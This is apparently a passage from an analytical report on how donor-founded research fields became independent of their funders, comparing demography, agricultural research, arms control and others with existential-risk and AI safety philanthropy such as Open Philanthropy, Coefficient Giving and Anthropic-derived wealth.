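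More recent writers describe the field in similar terms. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls it insular and says it grew up mainly outside universities, with overlapping networks of funders. It also repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's ideas descend partly from eugenics. This argument is about the history of ideas, whereas demography was connected to eugenics through grants and committee seats. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of the burdens of academic life but perhaps lost some of its strengths. That seems fair, since the faculty's rules helped to close Bostrom's institute but had also put outsiders on its hiring panels in its early years.

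Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, who studied the philanthropy behind this work, note that its donors all have trouble measuring their results. Environmental charities can measure carbon dioxide or count birds, but a donor who wants to prevent extinction has no such measure, and if nothing terrible happens, she still won't know whether her grants helped. She has to rely on indirect signs, and what counts as a good sign depends on what she already believes.

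Critics' best example is a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. They say it helped OpenAI to grow and so brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave a safety-minded donor some say in what the company did. Nobody can check what would have happened without the grant. MacArthur's evaluators could at least report that the world was not heading for the treaty the foundation wanted, but a donor to AI safety may never get such a clear report.

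### Money from AI companies

Some of the field's donors and leaders have been close to AI companies from the start. Campos and Schiff describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first groups to study the danger of AI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, his group's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Musk helped start OpenAI in the same year that he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Dario Amodei left OpenAI, where he had led a safety team, to found the rival company Anthropic.

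Anthropic's success could change the field's finances. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. If founders and staff gave shares worth 1 percent of that to an AI safety fund that spent 5 percent of its assets a year, it would spend $190 million a year, more than all AI safety philanthropy in 2024 by the estimate above. The field would then have a second very large source of money, which many people in it have wanted for years.

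But some of that money would pay for research on whether companies like Anthropic are safe. One effective altruist has compared this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute gradually becomes less able to report that a drug does not work. The closest parallel among the earlier fields is the nuclear think tanks that took money from weapons companies. An Anthropic employee who still owned shares might lose money if researchers persuaded a government to halt the company's work, whereas the Ford Foundation would have risked only embarrassment if demographers had decided that population growth was harmless.

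The comparison has limits. A weapons company's grant manager told Egeland and Pelopidas that the company's gifts helped its brand, whereas many people at Anthropic joined because they were afraid of AI. Some of them disagree with Anthropic's decisions and may fund its critics. They may also sell their shares before giving the money away, which would remove the direct financial interest, though not friendships or loyalty to former colleagues. The more likely problem is that thousands of donors who have worked at the same company, read the same documents and asked the same advisers will probably find similar projects convincing, and few of those projects will be campaigns to shut Anthropic down.

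The effective altruist who made the drug comparison also suggested checking whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the rest of the field over the next five years. Slower growth would be some evidence of influence but not proof, since such groups might also be worse run or less convincing.

Company money influences research through more than charitable donations. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors of the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study claimed that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Companies also pay far more than universities or charities and control access to the most advanced systems, so a researcher with no charitable funding may still depend on a company for a job or a model to study.

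A few groups have turned donors away. The Alignment Research Center, a charity that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, had accepted a grant from Open Philanthropy but later avoided its money for a time because of conflicts of interest. The centre could do this because other donors were keen to support it. Open Philanthropy's lukeprog said his organisation would be willing to fund it again. According to one critic of Open Philanthropy, when a well-known group refuses the largest donor, it takes a large share of smaller donors' money and leaves lesser-known groups more dependent on the largest donor.

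### How independent is the field so far?

Existential-risk studies lacks a broad and stable base of funding. Its largest donor, Good Ventures, is also one of its founders, and several of the others are individuals who could stop giving at short notice. New wealth from AI companies may reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures, but much of that money will come from people with similar beliefs and, in some cases, a financial interest in the field's conclusions.

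Researchers and donors have both shaped the field's agenda. Bostrom and his colleagues chose the original questions when they had to fit them around other people's grants, and the donors came to share their concerns. The donors have since decided which parts of the subject grow. By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had spent more than five times as much on AI as on its general programme for global catastrophes. In biosecurity, as Lentzos complained, Open Philanthropy's interest drew experienced people towards worst-case scenarios.

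Existential-risk researchers have seriously criticised their own field, which is far younger than demography was when its members began to publish comparable criticism. Cremer and Kemp wrote their critique while working at two of the institutions that the donors had helped to fund, but they mostly attacked methods and values. Factual findings that would embarrass the donors are harder to produce, because there is so little data on events that have never happened. Researchers at Bostrom's institute did estimate that natural dangers have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. This estimate supported the donors' view that technology is the greater threat, and it may well be right. The closest thing to an unwelcome finding came from Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity that Open Philanthropy had funded. It closed one of its main programmes because it could not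 tell whether the work was doing good or speeding up dangerous AI.

The field has not yet had to survive without its large donors. It had a brief warning in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a large new source of grants disappeared. The Oxford institute had outlived Martin's support because Open Philanthropy replaced it with more funding, but neither donor could protect the institute from the faculty that employed its staff.

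## Routes to independence compared

The seven fields did very differently on the four tests.

| Field | Money | Agenda | Findings | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demography | Mostly passes: public grants replaced the founders', but mainly from one government | Partly: new subjects, with fertility still central | Passes late: the 1986 report rejected much of the founders' economics | Mostly passes: the centres survived, the surveys only in part |
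| Agricultural research | Passes: founders gave under a tenth within ten years | Partly: new subjects, but donors earmark the money | Mixed: some criticism from inside, while the main claim held up | Passes: all four original centres are open |
| Area studies | Passes: universities pay the professors | Mostly passes: funders affect regions and languages, not questions | Passes: scholars opposed the policies they were meant to serve | Passes so far: the loss of Title VI money is recent |
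| Arms control | Weak: a few foundations still matter a great deal | Weak: MacArthur could change a project's subject | Mixed: often against the government, rarely against foundations | Partly: university centres are safer than independent groups |
| Cognitive science | Passes: universities and public agencies pay | Passes: psychologists dominate, not donors | Passes easily: Sloan had no theory to defend | Passes |
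| Biosecurity | Mixed: governments pay for most work, one donor for much of the work on catastrophes | Mixed, for the same reason | Unclear: too little evidence on either side | Passes: government money arrived after the anthrax attacks |
| Existential-risk studies | Fails: the largest donor is a founder | Partly: researchers chose the first questions, donors choose which grow | Partly: strong criticism of methods, few testable findings | Untested |

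Cognitive science did best on the tests of independence, but Sloan had asked so little of it that its members had little to resist. In the other fields, success on one test was a poor predictor of success on another. The agricultural centres stopped relying on their founders' money fastest but still cannot choose their own research questions. Arms control has kept its university centres open for fifty years without finding a steady source of income. The fields that gained some independence used one or more of six routes.

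### A government takes over the cost

A government can pay for a whole profession, not just the few centres and fellowships a foundation can support. As public money grows, the founders supply a smaller share of the field's income and have less power over anyone in it. University demographers took this route when they turned from the Ford Foundation to the NIH and its panels of scientists for funding.

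Demographers who worked for USAID had also moved to public money, but the agency wanted lower birth rates, as the founders had. Who judges the proposals therefore seems to matter more than whether the money is public. One large exception is the 1986 report, which USAID itself requested.

No government took over the funding of arms control research, and where governments do fund a field, they can withdraw faster than a foundation. MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees about three years' notice. In early 2025, 16 of the 17 laboratories that an American agricultural research programme supported at American universities received orders to stop work, according to the Pulitzer Center. One of them, a soybean laboratory at the University of Illinois, closed and laid off 30 people. The exception was a laboratory at Kansas State University that works on cereals that can cope with a changing climate.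 Its former interim director credited a Republican senator with protecting its budget, which now lasts only a year at a time. Researchers who depend on a senator to protect their funding are not obviously more independent than those who depend on a foundation.

To follow the demographers, existential-risk researchers would need a science agency that funded the subject as a whole and had other scientists judge the proposals. Governments have so far preferred narrower work, such as testing AI systems and preparing for outbreaks. A review panel would also be hard to fill, because the field has few established specialists and many of them have worked at institutes with the same donors. Governments that want a large AI industry would not welcome some of the field's recommendations, such as slowing down AI. Arms-control scholars had a similar problem with governments that were buying missiles.

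### Many donors dilute the founders

A donor's threat to leave is less frightening if others can make up the loss. Suppose one funder supplies a share *s* of a field's income. The others supply 1 − *s*, so to fill the gap they must raise their giving by:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Funder that leaves | Share of income | Others must give this much more |
|---|---|---|
| One of several large donors (illustrative) | 20% | 25% |
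| MacArthur, on Toma's figures | 32% | 47% |
| MacArthur, on ORS Impact's figures | 45% | 82% |
| A dominant founder (illustrative) | 75% | 300% |

As a funder's share of a field's money grows, the burden of replacing it grows much faster. Other donors could plausibly increase their giving by 25 percent in a year or two, but they are unlikely to quadruple it because another funder has lost interest.

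Having many donors may offer little protection if most of them are small. Carnegie Corporation describes an index of peace and security grants that counted 1,471 grants in 2018, worth roughly $240 million. Half were for $40,000 or less, so that half added up to at most about $30 million, or an eighth of the total. Three foundations, including MacArthur, supplied nearly 40 percent.

CGIAR very successfully reduced its dependence on its founders by recruiting governments and the World Bank before Ford and Rockefeller stepped back. Its individual centres are less secure. CIMMYT, the wheat and maize centre in Mexico, received 56 percent of its 2023 grant income from two donors. The Gates Foundation gave $40.9 million and USAID $34.7 million of the $135.1 million total, according to Agro & Food Processing's *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security*.

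On those figures, CIMMYT's other donors could have replaced USAID by giving 35 percent more. But the centre's director put the loss of American money at $60 million, perhaps because other American grants also ended or because the budget had grown since 2023. Based on 2023 income, replacing that amount would require the remaining donors to give 80 percent more. The State Department's one-off $32 million reduces the required increase to 37 percent for one year.

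Dilution by new donors also did little to increase CGIAR's control of its agenda, because each donor had its own wishes. CGIAR (2025) expected $201.7 million in new pooled contributions for 2026, a third less than in its 2025 budget. Donors had earmarked 46 percent of this money, although pooled funding is supposed to be the flexible part of CGIAR's income. CGIAR had outgrown its first two philanthropic partners half a century earlier, but by June 2026 it was looking for new ones.

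Existential-risk studies needs several large donors that could replace one another. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) proposes a good test of this: whether anyone else could become a charity's majority funder if the main one withdrew. He thinks Coefficient Giving's grantees would often fail it. In AI safety, he says, Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. Longview Philanthropy may be an exception, since it directed more than $50 million in 2025, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, though not all of that went to AI.

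Coefficient Giving has made some progress in diversifying its donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. That was more than twice what those donors had given the year before. If Good Ventures supplied 80 percent of the total and then stopped, the other donors would have to give five times as much to keep the total steady. At 95 percent, a critic's estimate from around the end of 2024, they would have to give twenty times as much. These figures cover every cause Coefficient Giving supports, including malaria and farm animals, so the share for existential risk could be quite different. The other donors also give with Coefficient Giving's help, so adding them diversifies the sources of money more than the judgment about how to spend it.

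Lewars would like people with new AI wealth, which he thinks could exceed $37 billion, to create rivals to Coefficient Giving. He discloses that he runs an advisory firm and a small fund that might benefit. He also sets out the main objections, which are that new foundations might hire from the same circle of people and that several independent funders are more likely than one to back something harmful. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, the chance that at least one of five funders judging separately will approve it is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵).

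He replies that a handful of funders can consult each other before any of them goes ahead. That would help, but funders who consult each other also tend to adopt each other's opinions, so if one dislikes an applicant, the others may too. To get independent second opinions, the field would have to accept a few more bad grants.

### Universities absorb the field

A scholar whose salary comes from teaching can offend a donor and keep her job. Teaching salaries helped historians of China oppose the Vietnam War, and they gave cognitive scientists some security after the Sloan Foundation stopped funding their field.

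The transfer often leaves out part of the field, such as area studies' teaching in less common languages. A discipline may also absorb the scholars but give them little credit for work on the subject they came from.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute never really became part of the university. Its researchers relied on outside money and fixed-term contracts, and the faculty above them had little to lose by closing the institute. For existential-risk research to gain a lasting place in universities, departments would have to want specialists in it for their own reasons, probably because students chose the courses and the research did well in established journals. A philosopher or a political scientist could find a place in a department more easily than someone whose work fits no discipline.

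For AI researchers, pay is another obstacle. Coefficient Giving says that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies, far more than a professor's salary. Universities will therefore probably keep the people who most value the freedom to choose their subject, and those whose subjects no company needs. That might be good for dissent, but it could leave professors with little access to the systems they criticise.

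### An endowment replaces grants

The capital an endowment needs is the yearly cost divided by the share of the fund it spends each year. A centre that costs $2 million a year and spends 4 percent needs $50 million:

$2 million ÷ 0.04 = $50 million

An endowment that pays out 5 percent a year would need $40 million to provide $2 million annually. To keep up with 3 percent inflation while paying out 4 percent, it would need to earn about 7 percent a year after fees.

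Maize breeders wanted an endowment for their seed collections in the 1950s but found no donor. The Global Crop Diversity Trust, an international organisation founded in 2004, now provides one for some of the world's most important collections. Its endowment stood at $404 million at the end of 2025, according to the Crop Trust's *2025 Financial Statements*. That year it spent about $10 million from the fund, or 2.5 percent, and earned $56 million on its investments. The fund grew by more than $40 million, although new gifts came to just $57,000.

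More than half of the gifts came from two governments. The Crop Trust's *Donors and Funding Status 30 June 2026* (2026) lists $83 million from Germany and $81 million from the United States, out of $302 million. In 2025 the American government stopped many of its grants for crop research within weeks, but the $81 million was already in the endowment. A donor that may later change its mind can still do lasting good by giving capital while it is interested.

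The Crop Trust has two advantages that a research centre may not have. Seeds need much the same care every year, so nobody has to rethink the fund's purpose. The trust also has no parent institution, whereas Cornell's peace programme depended on the university, which never paid its share. Scripps's small endowment for demography may be a better guide for researchers. It paid for two men who forecast the opposite of what Scripps had feared, and neither had to ask for a grant to be renewed.

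Endowing ten existential-risk centres at $50 million each would cost $500 million, less than 2 percent of the AI wealth Lewars expects. Endowing all of the field's work would cost far more. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety alone came to $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, and an endowment that paid out 4 percent a year would need nearly $4 billion to match the 2025 grants.

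The larger obstacle is the donors' view of the danger. Someone who thinks the next few years will decide whether humanity survives AI has little reason to pay for research in 2060. Coefficient Giving's leaders say they have been giving more attention to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon, and have started preparing to spend faster if it does. That makes sense if they are right, but it means the donors who worry most are the least likely to give the field permanent money. An endowment would also need to be held by a body that no single faculty controls, and it would keep paying the staff its founders first chose unless somebody else made the later appointments.

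### Other people want what the field produces

Some fields survive because outsiders need their data, methods or graduates. Demographers can forecast how many schools a district will need, and the United Nations relies on surveys that began partly as a way to promote birth control. An employer can need a population forecast without sharing the founders' fear of population growth.

But people may rely on something without paying for it. Bayer counts on CIMMYT to spot new crop diseases early, yet spends its research money mainly on things it can sell. Arms-control experts have even fewer paying customers, and the buyers with the most money for nuclear expertise are governments with nuclear weapons and the companies that make those weapons. Evaluators for the MacArthur Foundation thought the nuclear field's main strength was publishing work and discussing it at events, and found that the field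 lacked a shared identity and had done little to build public support.

Existential-risk studies has gone furthest along this route in AI safety. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety. Its first full programme had five fellows. Coefficient Giving reports that each round now has about 100 and that MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants. MATS says more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security, and they make up a noticeable part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

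These AI specialists no longer need a grant from the founders, but many now depend on a company whose products they are supposed to judge. They would be freer if insurers, hospitals, regulators and companies that only use AI also hired them. The reinsurance company Amlin set a small precedent when it supplied a fifth of the Oxford institute's early income, presumably because it had business reasons to understand rare disasters. Researchers who study volcanic winters or the collapse of civilisations may find a few such customers, but the market for their work is much smaller than the market for AI specialists.

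### Scholars inside the field revolt

The Asia scholars of the late 1960s had a committee, a journal and a cause that mattered to people outside their field, and universities were still hiring. Their revolt brought in no money, but it changed which questions scholars considered respectable.

Demography's critics published freely but changed the field less, partly because most of them worked at its edges. Elkind found that the bigger change, at Cairo, came from a women's movement with allies inside the foundations, so it is weak evidence that the field was independent of them.

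Existential-risk researchers have already begun to criticise their field, and several funders have offered to pay for more criticism. These offers are welcome, but a critic with a grant still has to consider how criticism might affect the next one. Lewars has sat in meetings where organisations planning their strategy asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He works across many causes, so these may not have been existential-risk groups, but Coefficient Giving is also the largest donor to existential-risk research. Sustained criticism probably needs a journal the donors do not fund and some senior people with permanent posts.

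### Leaving the founders' money and keeping their ideas

Only the last of these routes is directly about ideas, and the others can succeed without changing the founders' assumptions. Demography and the agricultural centres both kept much of their founders' thinking after other donors took over, because the people and methods the founders chose long outlasted their grants.

Scholars also sometimes criticise their funders or their own field. Area-studies scholars attacked American policy while Title VI paid for their students' fellowships, and Cremer and Kemp criticised existential-risk studies from inside two of its main institutes. Such criticism is good evidence that donors do not control what scholars say, since the donors evidently did not stop it. It is weaker evidence that donors do not select who works in a field, because a few tolerated critics can work in a field where the donor has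 chosen nearly everyone else.

Existential-risk studies could soon become financially independent and still not set its own agenda. Coefficient Giving is gaining donors, but it also plans to be more active in deciding what should exist. According to its letter, many of its best grants came only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less set up the organisation themselves. Sloan, by contrast, let Miller and his colleagues set the boundaries of cognitive science. In the same letter, Coefficient Giving warns against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees almost like subcontractors. But an organisation that a funder designed and staffed will probably share the funder's view of the problem, whoever pays for it later.

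### How new fields become established

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) try to explain why some new fields take hold and others disappear. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, they treat a new field as something like a social movement, whose members promote a programme that others in their profession resist. They suggest that a movement is more likely to start when respected scholars are unhappy with the dominant ideas. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get jobs, money and data, and have places to meet possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and departments. Members must also present their ideas in terms of what other scholars already care about.

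A foundation can supply jobs and meeting places almost immediately, which helps explain why donor-built fields can grow quickly before they have convinced many outsiders. It may also explain why these fields are fragile. Arms control had centres, fellowships and conferences, but when its donors left, few scholars outside the field felt they needed its work.

The theory explains how fields get established, but even a very well established field may not be independent. The theory is more useful here if it is also applied to the rebels inside a field, who need the same things its founders once needed. The Asia scholars had nearly all of them, including a war that their colleagues in other departments also cared about. The scholars who wanted to study the abolition of nuclear weapons had a complaint and some standing, but MacArthur controlled too much of the money. Many donors, university posts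 and endowments all help by giving rebels resources that the founders cannot take back.

Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) reasonably objects that Frickel and Gross offer a list of helpful conditions more than a general theory, and say little about how particular institutions and sources of money produced particular changes. Frickel and Gross count resources as helpful, but their theory doesn't distinguish between a five-year grant and a teaching job. The histories suggest that a critic would be safer with the teaching job.

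People concerned about existential risk took an early interest in this research. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for an institute that studied the dangers of AI, some years before existential-risk studies received its largest grants. Frickel told him that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. He thought ideas win because their supporters organise, build alliances and defeat their opponents. He also mentioned Mikaila Arthur's work on how social movements outside universities change what happens inside them, a pattern that fits both the Vietnam protests and the campaign before Cairo.

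If he is right, good arguments alone will not make existential-risk studies independent of its donors. Its members have places to meet and much of the money, but most of both come from people who share the founders' aims. Scholars in neighbouring subjects are better placed to start a rival programme. Disaster researchers, for example, have their own jobs and journals, and they already study how several dangers combine, one of the gaps Cremer and Kemp found in existential-risk studies.

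## What the comparison can and cannot show

The older fields are a useful guide to existential-risk studies only if foundations influenced them, and historians disagree about how much they did. Historians write mostly about fields that survived. Existential-risk studies also differs from the older fields in ways that may weaken the comparison.

### The dispute over foundation influence

Robert Arnove's collection *Philanthropy and Cultural Imperialism* (1980) presented large foundations as a means of *cultural hegemony*, in which a ruling class keeps its position by getting everyone else to accept its worldview. Donald Fisher similarly argued that Rockefeller grants helped social scientists pass as neutral experts, which limited how far anyone could challenge the existing order. Inderjeet Parmar's *Foundations of the American Century* (2012) connected the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations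 with the rise of American power.

The sociologist Martin Bulmer has been their main opponent. *Bulmer and the Historical Sensibility* describes his long argument with Fisher over a Rockefeller fund whose aims Bulmer considered mainly scientific. In *Some observations on the history of large philanthropic foundations*, Bulmer replied that nobody had proved the hegemony theory and that many of the people involved did not fit it. Andrew Carnegie, for example, wanted to abolish the British monarchy and the House of Lords, and Beardsley Ruml, who directed about $25 million of Rockefeller money to the social sciences in the 1920s, was a Czech labourer's grandson. Bulmer also quotes the historians Barry Karl and Stanley Katz, who thought the criticism was mostly populist and began from a suspicion of ill-gotten wealth. That may explain why people made the criticism, but it does not show whether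 the criticism was right.

Family background is weak evidence against elite control, since a labourer's grandson can spend a rich man's money as the rich man would like. Bulmer's better example is Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a major attack on the treatment of black Americans, which the Carnegie Corporation paid for. Critics can answer with the Russell Sage Foundation's *Social Science for What?*, which argues that foundations exercised control by limiting what was open to debate, and treated the main beliefs of American liberals as beyond dispute. Myrdal asked Americans to live up to ideals that most of them already professed, so his book stayed within those limits. But if both conservative and reforming research count as signs of elite control, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

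The Rockefeller Foundation's own files contain evidence for both sides. Under its 1929 policy for the social sciences, it was "inadvisable" to try to influence findings through the choice of researchers, problems or methods. Five years later Raymond Fosdick, a trustee and future president of the foundation, warned his colleagues that money gave them "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour". Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, quotes his remark that if a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it. The policy and the warning are compatible, because researchers can choose questions they expect a foundation to fund even when it doesn't try to influence their findings.

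Recipients also had their own plans. *The Rockefeller Foundation and the International Funding of Science* (Tournès, 2022) describes how the French historian Fernand Braudel took American money for research on the world's regions but used it for his own long-term history of civilisations. Tournès sees this neither as Americans imposing their model nor as Braudel resisting them. Braudel ran an important institution, so he could bargain with foundations in a way that a student applying for a fellowship could not.

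### Molecular biology as a test

Molecular biology explains living things through their molecules, such as proteins and DNA. It is a good test of foundation influence because one Rockefeller Foundation officer, Warren Weaver, ran a large programme for it from 1933 to 1951 and left detailed records. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly".

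In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards had mostly given universities money for buildings and endowments and let them choose their own research. Weaver, who was trained in mathematics, chose the projects himself. He usually gave about $6,700 a year for three years to work that applied a technique from physics or chemistry to a biological problem. For example, he paid Theodor Svedberg to adapt the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them very fast, for biochemistry. By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects. Kohler found that few recipients of the biochemistry grants were conventional biochemists, and that the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent.

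Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, objected in 1934 that such a plan would tempt scientists to change subjects to get grants. He thought Weaver had picked some projects because they "fitted into the foundation scheme" rather than because they were likely to work. The trustees asked for more careful selection, but they also ended the grants that universities could spend as they liked, which gave Weaver more control.

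In 1936, Weaver admitted that much of the money had only added to the quantity of research, though he believed that some projects would not have happened without it. He later told an interviewer that the way to judge a proposal was by the ability of the person making it, and that the exact problem hardly mattered. This suggests that he influenced biology mostly by choosing people.

Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, argues that leading scientists and their sponsors together steered biology towards a shared vision of science and society. Weaver did offer the trustees such a vision. In 1934 he asked whether genetics might allow people to "breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could make human behaviour more rational. Kohler puts more weight on office politics. In his account, the connection with psychiatry and social problems protected Weaver's basic science during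 the Depression, and by the end of 1937 Weaver had gladly handed research on sex and hormones to another division. Whether historians see a plan for social control depends on whether they take Weaver's appeals to the trustees at face value or as a way to get money for chemistry.

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am questioned whether the Rockefeller Foundation had been central to the development of molecular biology, and four other historians published replies. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) summarises the argument. Abir-Am accepted that Rockefeller money had helped to bring the tools of physics into biology. But she thought molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s, and that the foundation's policy in the 1930s could not explain why it did. By the 1960s governments were paying for much more of the research.

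García Deister adds the case of François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who explained in 1961 how a bacterium switches on its genes for digesting lactose. They had been studying different problems on different floors of the Pasteur Institute in Paris when they realised that their results described the same mechanism. When the chemist Linus Pauling asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money in 1945, he listed the central problems of biology, and gene regulation was not among them. The foundation helped to equip Monod's laboratory, but it could not have commissioned the discovery, because nobody had thought to look for it.

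Tournès notes, however, that Monod himself went to the California Institute of Technology on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1936 and later helped to establish molecular biology in France, partly on that institute's model. Weaver's programme therefore seems to have affected who studied the molecules of living things and which tools they used much more than what they found.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

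The table lists some evidence that would help to show whether a funder led researchers or followed them.

| Evidence | If the funder led | If the funder followed |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers took up a subject | After the funder showed an interest | Before the funder showed an interest |
| What narrowly rejected applicants did next | Moved to something the funder liked | Found other money and carried on |
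| Research in places the funder did not reach | Developed later or differently | Developed in much the same way |
| What happened to people with unwelcome results | Lost their grants | Kept their grants |

The evidence from timing is mixed in molecular biology. Biologists had been promoting physical and chemical methods throughout the 1920s, so Weaver did not invent the idea, but his grants probably moved particular people into the subject. Timing can also mislead. Notestein changed his views on population after the Rockefeller Foundation began to fund him, but colonial rule in Asia was ending in the same years.

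Applicants a foundation almost funded would be a better guide, because they resembled the successful ones in most other ways. Bulmer suggests asking whom the trustees consulted, and whether those advisers also received grants. Kay reports in *Molecules, Cells, and Life* that Weaver relied on leading biologists for advice, including Flexner, who had doubts about the programme. A foundation that consults its critics is less likely to hear only its own opinions, though Weaver's trustees mostly overruled Flexner.

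How quickly evidence can correct a mistake probably matters as much as who funds the research. If Weaver had held a wrong theory of proteins, somebody with an ultracentrifuge or an X-ray machine might have disproved it within a few years. Coale and Hoover assumed that smaller families would save more, and this assumption guided population policy for decades before a major review found little support for it.

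### A donor's search for precedents

Open Philanthropy looked for precedents while building a field of its own. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled early AI-risk research, and also searched earlier histories of philanthropy and the *Almanac of American Philanthropy*, a collection of case studies. He read or skimmed more than 50 books. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but the other fields much more quickly, and warned that his impressions of those other fields were more likely to be wrong.

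Muehlhauser found that the obvious methods often work, and that fields differ greatly in who pays for them, how actively the funders steer, and how much growth comes from outside events. Neoliberal economists, for example, patiently supported sympathetic academics, but he thought they may have succeeded mainly because their policies suited big business and the rich. He doubted that the same strategy would work as well for ideas without wealthy beneficiaries.

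Bioethics was his most impressive case. He estimated that funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s and probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. An unusual gap in the American medical profession helped them. From 1903 through the 1970s, the American Medical Association left ethical questions largely to each doctor's judgment, so nobody was ready to speak for the profession when heart transplants and research scandals raised new questions. European doctors faced the same new technology, but their professional societies had kept their authority over ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia without giving bioethicists a major role. This suggests that the American funders needed a field where no professional body was already exercising that authority, although a proper comparison would also have to consider how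 much money European bioethicists had.

Muehlhauser also examined two fields that grew very slowly. *Cryonics* is the freezing of people whom medicine cannot save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. *Molecular nanotechnology* is the proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. When the American government set up a large nanotechnology programme in 2003, it mostly left out Eric Drexler, who had created the field, and instead funded more feasible chemistry and materials science.

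In both fields, advocates appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring subjects. Those scientists then tried to keep them out. According to one cryonics supporter, specialists in the effects of cold on living tissue changed their society's rules to stop people involved in cryonics from joining. But as Muehlhauser acknowledged, both ideas may have been too implausible to attract scientists, in which case politer advocates might have done no better.

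### The missing failures

Even these two fields lasted long enough for someone to write about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foundations try to build 40 fields and ten survive. Historians write about nine of the ten survivors but only three of the 30 failures. Someone who read all 12 histories would find nine successes and conclude that field-building works 75 percent of the time, when the true figure is 25 percent.

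The social survey movement shows what such a reader might miss. In 1907 the newly formed Russell Sage Foundation gave $27,000 for a study of working people's lives in Pittsburgh. The study filled six volumes, and other cities asked for surveys. In 1912 the foundation created a department to encourage them. Bulmer reports that the foundation's support sustained the movement, which lost momentum in the later 1920s and had nearly disappeared by the mid-1930s. The movement had money, staff and public interest, but it fails the survival test, which nearly all the better-known fields pass at least in part.

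Popular accounts also tend to simplify the successes. The forum post *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation* recommends an essay on how "one dude called Warren Weaver" basically created molecular biology. A donor who reads only such accounts will probably expect too much from a good programme officer.

Biophysics has the opposite problem, because a historian of fields may find little trace of an influential subject. Weaver called it an "orphan subject" in 1938, and the Rockefeller Foundation was unwilling to pay for the chairs and laboratories it lacked. Kay says it did not become a proper discipline until well into the 1950s, but its techniques still had a major effect on biology, so researchers who want their ideas to spread may not always need a field.

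The older fields are also less separate than they look in a table. Ford and Rockefeller both helped build demography, the agricultural centres and area studies, often at about the same time. American universities and government research budgets were growing quickly in those years, which made it easier for many fields to replace foundation money. Because these three fields became less dependent on foundations during the same period of growth, they are weaker evidence than if they had done so in different countries and decades.

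Muehlhauser asked how fields grow, the first thing a donor about to build one needs to know. He did not ask how fields become independent of their donors. He came closest when he asked whether the early funders of bioethics had steered the field or mostly responded to proposals, but he learned little about this from the histories he read. The cases also did not show him how a field's members come to reject their funders' beliefs, because he was not looking for that.

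### How existential-risk studies is different

The lack of past existential catastrophes makes donors' mistakes harder to correct. The 1986 review of population research could compare savings rates in countries with fast and slow population growth, but nobody can compare worlds where humanity did and did not go extinct. Researchers can test how today's AI systems behave or how fast a virus spreads, but they still need considerable judgment to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe from the results. A mistaken belief shared by donors and researchers may therefore last longer than such beliefs did in demography.

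Many donors and researchers also come from one movement, effective altruism. This makes it easier for donors to select researchers who already share their views, so they have less need to control the research. Agreement between donors and researchers is therefore a poor sign of donor influence, because many of the researchers would hold the same views without the grants.

Donors to existential-risk research are unusually open about what they want. In the 1920s Ruml's fund did not want recipients to mention its support publicly, whereas Open Philanthropy published Muehlhauser's survey and explained that it expected to use the lessons in its work on AI. Openness helps outsiders allow for a donor's bias and gives critics a clear position to attack. This is a reason to expect more independence than in the older fields, but applicants can also learn from it exactly what to propose.

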